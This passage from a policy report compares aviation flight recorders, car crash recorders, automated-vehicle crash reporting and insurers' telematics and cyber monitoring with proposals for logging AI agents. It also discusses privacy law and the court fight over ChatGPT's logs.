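|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Instrument readings from the last 25 hours | Accident investigators and the airline | Finding the cause of an accident | Little, since it holds no speech |
| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and other cockpit sounds | Accident investigators, and occasionally a court | Finding the cause of an accident | Investigators can't publish the audio, and the regulator can't use it to penalise pilots |
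| Flight-data monitoring | Instrument readings from routine flights | The airline's analysts; the US regulator receives aggregates | Finding risky patterns before an accident | No penalties based on the data, except for crimes and deliberate acts |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Written accounts from pilots, controllers and others | NASA's analysts, then anybody once NASA has removed the names | Learning from mistakes and near misses | Anonymity, and usually no penalty for an unintentional violation |

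### Aviation's four systems

On US airliners built since August 2002, the flight data recorder stores 88 kinds of reading, such as airspeed, altitude and rudder position. Federal rules fix the range, accuracy and sampling rate of each, so investigators can read the record from any airline's aircraft in much the same way. The recorder constantly writes over its oldest data, but a serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the overwriting and preserves the final hours.

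The cockpit voice recorder has stricter rules because it records what people say. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, may publish the parts of the transcript relevant to an accident, but federal law forbids it to release the audio. Someone suing over a crash can obtain more only if a judge reviews the material privately and decides that a fair trial requires it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, can't use the recording to fine them or suspend their licences.

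In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its power stayed on, so the voice recorder kept running. It held only two hours of sound and recorded over the entire event before anybody stopped it. Congress has since ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders.

Flight-data monitoring uses much the same readings as the crash recorder, but takes them from routine flights. Software checks the data for events such as a landing approach that was too fast. Because the airline also has data from flights where nothing went wrong, it can calculate how often these approaches happen at each airport. EU rules require airlines to monitor their larger aircraft this way, while in the United States it is voluntary. In FAA-approved programmes, airlines remove the crew's identities from the data, and often only a "gatekeeper" from the pilots' union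 can identify a crew to ask what happened.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a near miss in 1974. A United crew misread the approach instructions for Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misread the same instructions, descended too early and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

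The FAA funds the reporting system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, provided the FAA hasn't found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. Trout and colleagues want the standards agency NIST to run a similar database for AI.

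### Recorders in private cars

Nearly all new US cars have an event data recorder, usually in the unit that controls the airbags. A federal rule, 49 CFR Part 563, makes installation optional but sets out what a recorder must store, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking and wearing a seat belt, and when the airbags fired. It also requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available.

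A car's event data recorder saves a record when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Under the original rule, it keeps data from the five seconds before the crash. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, extended this to 20 seconds. The rule doesn't require sound, location or the driver's name, so the recorder reveals much less about people than a cockpit microphone does.

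Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's crash recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anybody else needs the owner's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Researchers may not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle's identification number. The act covers only the crash recorder, not the much larger stream of data that connected cars send to manufacturers, some of which have sold driving data for insurers to use.

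### The crash order for automated driving

Neither of these car laws requires anyone to report a crash to a regulator, but NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) does for automated vehicles. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. Its rules differ for driver assistance, where a person must supervise the car constantly, and automated driving, where the system does all the driving, at least under some conditions.

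| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag firing, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | 5 days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

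The deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash. The order defines notice broadly, so a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts even if the company hasn't verified it. NHTSA says it wants reports while the evidence is still fresh. The deadline in California's AI law starts at discovery instead, which leaves companies more room to argue that an allegation hasn't started the clock.

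The order also specifies in advance the only three parts of the form that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the automation was designed for, and the written narrative. The company has to mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants to withhold and justify the request. NHTSA publishes the rest every month, after removing personal information. This exemption is much narrower than those in California and New York, which cover an AI developer's entire incident report. But it still lets companies ask to withhold the software version, which is one of the facts an outsider would most want to know.

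Crash reporting takes a modest amount of work. NHTSA estimates that a report takes two hours and that about 110 companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, or about 175 hours each. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A mandatory report can still be misleading. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

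Some commenters have since asked for independent verification of crash reports. NHTSA declined, arguing that verification would delay reports and that the agency already compares them with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. That is reasonable for cars because a serious crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses and a police file. A regulator would have far less to compare with a provider's report about a faulty AI refund agent.

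### What Waymo's mileage makes it possible to calculate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That works out to about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 expected over the same mileage at the human rate.

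The crash count alone could not show this, since it rises as the fleet grows. The mileage also shows which types of crash the cars avoid best. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected at the human rate (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169).

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers involves several choices that could change the result. Waymo raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag fired are a useful check because Waymo makes no such correction for them, and the reduction is also 82%.

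Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi that hits someone else's car adds one crashed vehicle to its fleet's record. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

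Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its comparison group includes drunk and tired drivers, which makes it the right group for judging whether the cars improve on today's traffic, but not whether they are safer than a careful, sober driver.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent study is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer police-reportable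 crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Which figure the law compels

Both studies take their crash counts mainly from reports that federal law requires, and their mileage from figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to rely on its mileage figures. A small error in those figures would make little difference, since Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 80% below the human rate if it had overstated its mileage by 10%.

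The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either because the companies don't publish their mileage. Zoox may have had fewer crashes because its cars were safer or because they drove less. Companies with good records also have more reason to publish their mileage, so voluntary data will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

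NHTSA has declined to require companies to report mileage under the order. It says that the order isn't meant for comparing companies on equal terms, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. That makes sense for finding a faulty part, but if the agency gets mileage only after noticing a problem, it can't use mileage to detect that problem.

California goes further than the federal order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require companies to report the miles they drive, though some provisions take effect later than others. The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, already collected mileage. According to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the commission asks companies in its pilot programmes for a verified figure for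 the miles each vehicle drives during passenger service. About 55% of Waymo's driverless miles were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, so California officials can require the company to account for much of its mileage. Under the federal order, nobody can require this for routine mileage in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

The two regulators also disagree about near misses. NHTSA refused to require reports of them because of the extra work. California DMV requires companies to report hard braking during testing as a substitute, which a computer can count without anyone having to judge what nearly happened. Companies must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, if it cuts the vehicle's speed by 3 metres per second or more on a road with a limit of at least 35 mph. Some of these events will be sensible reactions to other people's bad driving,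 so the count is only a rough measure of danger.

### Did recording and reporting make travel safer?

Flight recorders and crash reporting have probably made flying safer, but the best evidence comes from individual investigations rather than statistics. In 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB couldn't establish why. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. Neither aircraft's recorder stored rudder position. The NTSB took more than four years to conclude that the USAir rudder had probably moved the opposite way to the pilots' command, and it then attributed the United crash to the same fault. The FAA required recorders to store many more readings, including rudder position, and later ordered a redesign of the 737's rudder controls, which may have prevented more deaths.

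The overall effect on deaths is harder to measure. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that accident monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This may be because investigations help only where regulators can force manufacturers and operators to act on the findings. But richer countries were also buying newer aircraft and building safer roads, which could also account for some of the decline.

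The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and partly credits a joint programme in which government and industry used safety data to choose improvements. This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the FAA acknowledges that new aircraft and regulations also contributed. A controlled experiment would be unreasonable because it would require leaving flight recorders out of some airliners.

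Car recorders are easier to test than flight recorders. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared vehicles in Dutch and Belgian company fleets with similar vehicles that had no recorder, and estimated that recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The vehicles weren't assigned at random, and the reduction probably happened because drivers took more care when they knew their employer could check the data. Logging an AI agent won't make it more careful, although it might make the people who build it more careful.

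In support of its crash-reporting order, NHTSA cites investigations that the reports have informed, not a measured fall in crashes. Waymo's results are strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they can't show that the reporting requirement made the cars safer.

### How well the comparison fits AI

A crash recorder is useful because people know when to open it. Many AI failures produce no clear signal like the jolt that triggers a car's recorder. A refund agent that wrongly turns shoppers away keeps running normally, and its recorder could write over the evidence long before anybody noticed a pattern. The recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight wrote over evidence even though everyone on board knew that something had gone wrong.

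Developers could create artificial triggers, much as California did with hard braking. An agent's software could save the full record whenever the agent makes a payment after a failed lookup or skips an approval step, or when staff reverse its decision. But triggers only catch the kinds of failure somebody anticipated. Routine flight-data monitoring is therefore a better model for AI than the black box, because it also covers ordinary use and lets analysts look for new patterns and calculate rates.

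AI failures can also be far more numerous than fatal airline accidents, which are rare enough for the NTSB to spend a year or more on one. No agency could do that for each of 5,000 mistaken refunds, so investigators would have to group similar failures and examine a sample.

AI agents vary much more than aircraft do. A rudder position means the same thing on every airliner, but a refund tool may check the purchase date at one shop and not at another, and a developer can rewrite an agent's system prompt overnight. A common format could still cover the basics, such as the time, the model version, the tool called, any error and who approved the action. The 737 crashes show that a single missing field can matter a great deal, and for an AI agent that field could easily be the model version.

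Regulators could introduce a common format as Part 563 did, by standardising records without requiring anyone to keep them. This worked for cars because carmakers were already fitting recorders. It would be less effective for AI, because companies could keep fewer records. Standard forms also don't guarantee consistent answers. NHTSA found that companies had reported automated driving as driver assistance and vice versa, and chatbots and agents are harder to tell apart.

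The biggest difference between AI logs and flight recordings is that AI logs are full of customers' words. A trace containing only tool names, amounts and times is like flight data recorder output and could have similarly relaxed rules. Full conversations are more like cockpit voice recordings, so perhaps they should be opened only after a failure, and only to investigators who can't publish them. The privacy problem is greater than in a cockpit, though, where two or three professionals know about the microphone and mostly talk about the flight. An AI provider may hold conversations with millions of customers who mention their health, money or children.

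Aviation's rules protect the pilot, who may have made the mistake, so it helps to promise that the FAA won't use the recording as grounds for a penalty. That promise does nothing for the shopper in a refund log, who has done nothing wrong and needs limits on who can read the conversation and what else they can do with it. Ownership is also less clear than with a car, which usually has one owner who can consent to a download. The shopper, the retailer, the developer and the model host could all claim some say over the log.

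NASA's reporting system could transfer more easily, because it depends on people noticing problems rather than machines recording them. The engineer who sees strange behaviour in testing and the clerk who questions a refund are in much the same position as the United crew in 1974. Murdick and Vogel suggest safe harbours and tax incentives to encourage companies to take part. But NASA's system protects individuals who report honest mistakes, and only if there was no accident. A safe harbour that excused an AI company for harm it had already caused would be far more generous.

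## What car telematics and cyber insurance show

Flight recorders and crash reports mainly serve investigators and regulators, but insurers have also collected data about their customers. Car insurers have spent about two decades persuading drivers to let them record how they drive. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and computer failures, used to rely on what customers told them about their security and now measure much of it themselves.

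### How usage-based car insurance works

Car insurers traditionally set prices from facts such as a driver's age, address and past claims. Usage-based insurance adds telematics, data that a car or phone sends during a drive. The driver installs the insurer's phone app, plugs a device into the car, or lets a connected car upload the data. Common signals include mileage, hard braking, fast acceleration, speeding, phone use and late-night driving.

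The insurer combines these signals into a score, giving more weight to those that best predict claims. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, a good score can cut the premium by as much as 30% or 40%, while a driver the insurer considers risky may get no discount. The signals are only proxies for danger, so a nurse who drives home from night shifts may get a worse score than an equally careful driver who works days.

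When the insurer runs the programme, the driver knows which company is collecting the data and why, and may get a discount in return. But many drivers were reluctant to enrol, as Hill (2024) reported in the New York Times, so the industry also began to get driving data from companies that already had it. Drivers often knew much less about those arrangements.

### Are monitored drivers safer, or do safer drivers volunteer?

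*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) found that monitored drivers had fewer accidents both because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring and because volunteers became 30% safer while monitored. The paper used data on more than a million drivers, together with competitors' prices, to study an opt-in programme at a major US insurer. Drivers accepted a short period of tracking in return for a possible discount on future premiums. Because the tracking was temporary, the researchers could compare how the same people drove with and without it.

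A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose drivers who refuse monitoring make 10 claims a year per 100 drivers, and volunteers would make 8 without it. If monitoring cuts the volunteers' claims by 30%, they make 5.6. Comparing the two groups would suggest that monitoring reduces claims by 44%, although almost half of that gap existed beforehand. An insurer that based later premiums on 5.6 claims would also lose money if the volunteers returned to their old habits once the tracking ended.

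The 30% figure applies to drivers who volunteered, so it may not hold for those required to accept monitoring by law or by an employer. Still, it is much better evidence than most of what insurers cite for their safety programmes. *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that volunteers paid lower premiums and the insurer made higher profits. Even so, drivers were reluctant to enrol, so the insurer had to offer them large discounts.

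Jin and Vasserman also used an economic model to predict what would happen if drivers could take their monitoring data to a rival insurer. The first insurer would have less reason to pay people to be monitored, so it would monitor fewer of them and consumers would be worse off. In an earlier version of the paper, they reached the same conclusion about a rule that made the data public.

This argument is weaker for AI usage data, because providers already count requests for billing and would keep doing so even if every customer could send the figures to any insurer. It applies better to tests that an insurer pays for. If an insurer spent $20,000 testing a shop's refund agent and the shop could take the results to a cheaper insurer, the first insurer might not pay for the next test.

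### How General Motors sold its customers' driving data

General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver between 2016 and 2024, presenting the programme as a way to improve their driving. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in January 2025 that GM collected drivers' precise location as often as every three seconds and sold location and driving data without their informed consent.

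GM sold the data to two brokers, first Verisk and nearly three years later LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* lists what GM supplied, including names, addresses, mileage, hard braking and each time a driver exceeded 80 miles per hour. LexisNexis also received time stamps and seat belt data. The brokers used each car's identification number to link the driving data to a person, then sold reports on that person to insurers. Some insurers raised premiums as a result.

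The states that later sued said GM had sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. Most customers signed up at the dealership while buying a car, according to the states' account in Smalley's (2026) *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*. Employees allegedly earned bonuses for enrolling them, and GM ranked dealerships by their enrolment numbers. GM also told more than 370,000 customers that they weren't enrolled when they were. It then removed them from the programme without telling them, and allegedly left their data with the brokers and insurers.

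A Los Angeles prosecutor told LAist that the case began when one person asked for a copy of the data held about them and found location records in it. GM ended the programme in 2024 after the New York Times exposed the sales. In May 2026 it agreed to pay California $12.75 million, and in October it agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 35 other states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). The two settlements total more than eleven times what GM earned from the sales nationwide, which the Los Angeles County District Attorney put at about $20 million. A separate Texas lawsuit against GM, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, was still pending in October.

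The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that covers brokers who compile reports on individuals. For 20 years, it needs express consent to collect, use or share this data, with some exceptions.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* defines consent strictly. GM must tell the driver what data it will collect, why, who will receive it and how to withdraw consent, and it can't put this disclosure in a privacy policy or terms of service. Each unrelated service needs its own consent. GM can't reduce a car's performance because its owner refuses, unless the affected feature needs the data. It also can't call data anonymous if the car's identification number is attached.

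ConsumerAffairs' *General Motors, OnStar sold consumer data without consent* notes that Texas also sued the insurer Allstate over phone tracking. In the suit, filed in January 2025 against Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, Texas alleges that Arity paid the makers of popular phone apps to include its tracking code, gathered data from more than 45 million Americans, and sold the data to other insurers. People who installed an app to find cheap petrol would have had even less reason to expect an insurer to see their trips than GM's customers, who had at least joined a programme about driving. A phone also can't reliably show whether its owner was driving or was a passenger.

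### Collection, consent, resale or pricing?

GM could have justified collecting some of this data, since a programme that coaches drivers has to record their braking. Coaching less clearly requires a driver's location every few seconds. The FTC's order allows collection but limits it to what each stated purpose reasonably requires.

The FTC objected mainly to GM's misrepresentations about who would use driving data and why, rather than to the use of that data to set premiums. When an insurers' trade association asked it to drop the five-year ban, arguing that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller insurers, the FTC (2026) replied that GM's customers could still send their data directly to their insurers through phone apps and plug-in devices. California bars insurers from using driving behaviour to set rates, and Tech Newsday's *California AG says GM sold driver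 behaviour data without consent* (2026) reports that GM had to pay there even though premiums did not appear to rise.

GM's worst failure was selling drivers' data after promising not to. Drivers had given the data for one purpose, and GM sold it for another that could cost them money. A clearer sign-up form for driver coaching would not have excused the sale. The poor consent process made it worse, because many drivers didn't know they had given GM any data. When insurers used the data to set prices, the breach of privacy also became a financial loss, and drivers who didn't know about the reports had no chance to correct them or drive more carefully.

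An AI provider could make the same mistake with security records, such as Anthropic's 30-day logs. Selling an insurer a list of customers whose requests the provider's filters often blocked would mean reusing security data for pricing, much as GM reused coaching data. The brokers' method of identifying drivers would also attribute some behavior to the wrong party. A car's identification number identifies the owner even when a teenage son is driving. Similarly, a software firm's account with a provider may cover fifty retailers, only one of which has an agent that causes problems.

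### How cyber insurers replaced questionnaires

Early cyber insurers asked applicants to complete long questionnaires about their security, usually once a year. Applicants often got the answers wrong, sometimes deliberately. In 2022, for example, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer used it only to protect its firewall.

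Over the past decade, cyber insurers have added external scans of customers' systems. In minutes, software checks for weaknesses that an attacker could see over the internet, such as an out-of-date server or a login page that should be private. The insurer can repeat the scan throughout the policy and warn the customer about new weaknesses. But the scan can't show whether the customer has working backups or former employees can still log in.

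Cloud companies can see more of this because they run the customer's systems, so insurers have partnered with them to get data on how customers configure their security. In 2021, for instance, Google Cloud introduced a tool that scans a customer's cloud systems and produces a report the customer can send to participating insurers. Trout and colleagues report that automated scans and cloud partnerships made it practical to insure more small and medium-sized businesses, because detailed manual assessments cost too much for a small policy. Large companies with complicated risks still get them.

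AI insurers could take similar steps. An insurer could use a questionnaire to ask the retailer whether staff approve large refunds. For an outside scan, it could pose as a shopper and try to talk the refund agent into refunding an old kettle. This test would be cheap and wouldn't need the provider's help, but it wouldn't show which model version was running or how many conversations the agent handled. The insurer would need data from the provider, the model host or the retailer's developer to find that out.

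### Did monitoring reduce cyber losses?

Trout and colleagues argue that closer monitoring is worthwhile. Their main evidence is insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims, here including some legal costs. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, loss ratios in the lowest quartile were consistently more than 20% below the market's, and 29% below on average. The gap between the lowest and highest quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

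These figures are weak evidence because the insurers were grouped by loss ratio, the same result being compared. If 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best five and worst five would still be about 49 points apart on average, which is close to the gap in 2019. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, since Trout and colleagues note that some insurers known for their security services, such as Beazley, also report low loss ratios. A better test would first identify the insurers that monitor closely and then follow their results for several years.

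The gap could also have widened in 2020 simply because ransomware increased claims across the market. If one insurer has a loss ratio of 30% and another 80%, the gap is 50 points. If ransomware then increases both insurers' claims by half, the ratios become 45% and 120%, and the gap grows to 75 points even though neither insurer has improved relative to the other. Prices also affect the comparison, because an insurer that charges more for the same risk has a lower loss ratio.

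Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses to insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Insurers may have helped their customers become more secure, or the insured group may have been safer from the start because insurers turn away companies with poor security. Jin and Vasserman could separate these two effects for drivers, but the survey and the loss ratios don't make this possible for cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because criminals may be more willing to attack a company if they expect its insurer to pay the ransom.

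Monitoring can still be useful if it only helps insurers choose customers and set prices. The refund agent's insurer might charge a careful shop less without leading any shop to take more care. But a government that required providers to share data in the hope of preventing accidents would need stronger evidence than cyber insurance provides.

### What disclosure laws added

Even with better technology, cyber insurers lacked some of the information they needed. They were slow to share claims data with one another, and major insurers didn't form a partnership to pool it until 2021. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been hacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This would have made it harder for the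 company to fix the weakness and prevented anyone else from learning from it.

Governments supplied some of the missing data by making companies disclose attacks. California's breach-notification law, in force since 2003, was the first state law to require companies to tell people when someone had obtained certain personal data about them. Every other state has since passed one. The notices gave insurers and researchers a public record of who had suffered a breach, including companies that had never bought cyber insurance and so didn't appear in insurers' claims data. But the notices seldom give the full cost of a breach, and the laws don't cover an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing personal data.

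The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filled part of that gap in 2023. Its rules require public companies to disclose any cyber incident that matters to investors, whether or not it involves personal data, and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The SEC wrote the rules for investors, but insurers benefit too because the filings are public. Companies can leave out technical details that would hinder their response to an incident. Private companies don't have to file, and a public company may decide that an attack is too small to report.

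Congress passed a broader law in 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This requirement takes effect only when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has final rules in force. CISA proposed rules in 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The law thus produced no mandatory reports for at least its first four years. Even when reporting begins, insurers won't be able to read individual reports, because the law keeps them confidential and requires CISA to publish anonymised summaries.

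Trout argues that breach-notification and disclosure rules worked because insurers and their customers could hide less bad news and put more effort into preventing harm. This is plausible, but he gives no measure of how much harm the rules prevented. There is stronger evidence that the laws made available information that insurers had failed to collect or share, mostly by making incidents public. The state AI laws in California and New York keep developers' reports confidential, so they won't help insurers in the same way.

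These cyber laws, like the AI laws, don't supply any exposure data, such as how many companies were at risk or how much they used their systems.

### Sharing at the customer's request or by legal command

The GM case resembles AI insurance because GM, which held the driving records, was neither the insurer nor the insured. Similarly, the retailer insures its refund agent, but the provider holds many of the records. A driver who wants a discount can often avoid the carmaker by using the insurer's app, and a retailer can supply its own logs. But the retailer may need the provider to confirm which model version answered, or the software firm to separate its traffic from that of other shops.

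The retailer could ask the provider to send the retailer's insurer a monthly count of conversations, the model versions in use and the filter settings. A request modelled on the FTC's definition of consent would name the insurer, limit use of the data to pricing and tell the retailer how to stop the transfers. The retailer should also get a copy of the data, so that it can correct mistakes before they affect its premium. Unlike a driver, the retailer would have to keep sharing data, because an insurer can learn little about a new model from a few months of data on the one it replaced.

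The retailer can reasonably agree to share facts about its own business, but not its shoppers' messages, because the shoppers didn't buy the insurance and won't receive the discount. The FTC's order wouldn't settle who may consent for whom, since it protects people who use a car privately and excludes business-owned vehicles.

Consent can also become less voluntary over time. The order stops GM from punishing drivers who refuse to share data, but it doesn't stop an insurer from charging them more. If most shops shared their usage data and got 30% off their premiums, a shop with thin profit margins might feel it had to do the same. The car insurance study suggests that this could happen slowly, since many drivers turned down monitoring despite large discounts.

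Sharing on request has a more serious weakness as a source of data for regulators, because the companies that volunteer aren't typical. Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents equally often. The 300 most careful shops have one costly failure per 100,000 conversations and agree to share their data, while the other 700 have four and refuse. The shared data would show a regulator a rate of one, although the true average is 3.1. The regulator would also have no data from the shops that most needed attention. Only a legal duty can make those shops share it, just as breach-notification laws made companies disclose breaches they would have preferred to keep quiet.

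When the law requires a provider to share data, the people in the records can't refuse, so the law has to protect them in place of consent by limiting what the provider sends, who receives it and what they may use it for. Under the FTC's order, GM doesn't need a driver's consent to answer a lawful government request, investigate a possible safety defect or carry out a recall, but it does need consent to give the data to an insurer.

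The two approaches can also be combined. The order requires GM to give drivers a copy of their data on request, with some legal exceptions. A similar rule for AI would require the provider to give the retailer its own usage data on request, and let the retailer decide whether to share it.

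## Protecting the privacy of users and customers

Suppose the shopper with the broken kettle writes that she bought it for her mother, who has just had a stroke and can't lift a heavy one. Anyone who reads the full conversation learns the shopper's name, address and purchase, as well as details about the health of her mother, who never used the agent. The system prompt may also reveal the retailer's refund limits and how it handles complaints.

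### What data-protection law requires

In Europe, the main privacy rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The United States has no general federal equivalent, only state laws and rules for particular sectors. The GDPR protects living people, not companies, so the retailer has to protect its prompts by other means, such as contracts and trade-secret law.

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and can't then use it for an incompatible one. The shopper described her kettle to get a refund and would hardly expect an insurer to use her words to price the shop's policy. Data minimisation limits the company to the data that the purpose requires. An insurer measuring exposure needs the number of conversations but not their text.

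A company also needs one of the six lawful bases that the regulation lists. Consent is one, but it would be impractical to obtain from everyone whom shoppers mention. Another is a legal obligation, so a provider could justify sharing data more easily under a statute than under a private deal with an insurer. The obligation must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so a telemetry law in Illinois wouldn't provide a basis for sharing Europeans' data. A private deal would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", which would require the company to weigh its interests against those of the people in the records. Sharing health information, such as the mother's stroke, needs a further justification.

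The provider usually handles shoppers' data on the retailer's instructions, so it can't decide by itself to send shoppers' messages to the retailer's insurer. A law could require it to do so, however.

None of these rules applies to truly anonymous data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) uses three tests of anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Nobody should be able to use the data to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere about that person, or infer something specific about them. Deleting names is often not enough. If a refund log still contains a postcode, a purchase date and a mention of a stroke, a neighbour might easily recognise the family.

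### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how other people can obtain users' conversations without the users' consent. The New York Times and other publishers are suing over OpenAI's use of their articles and wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced them. The court first heard about deleted output logs in January 2025, according to Wang (2025) in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In May, Wang, the magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included conversations that users had chosen to delete, according to OpenAI's own account of the dispute, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

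OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, according to the company's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The court approved the change in October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

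The publishers also wanted to read conversations. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that they first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had kept, though OpenAI says the Times had earlier demanded 1.4 billion. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded OpenAI's business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so it would not have included conversations with a retailer's refund agent.

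OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this offer and that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders in January 2026. An auditor should be wary of a similar offer, because the audited company would be choosing the evidence.

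Wang thought users were protected well enough because OpenAI had removed or masked identifying details and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the logs. OpenAI says it also set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that weren't directly relevant. The restrictions on access probably matter more than the masking, since software that masks names and addresses could easily leave in the story about the kettle and the stroke.

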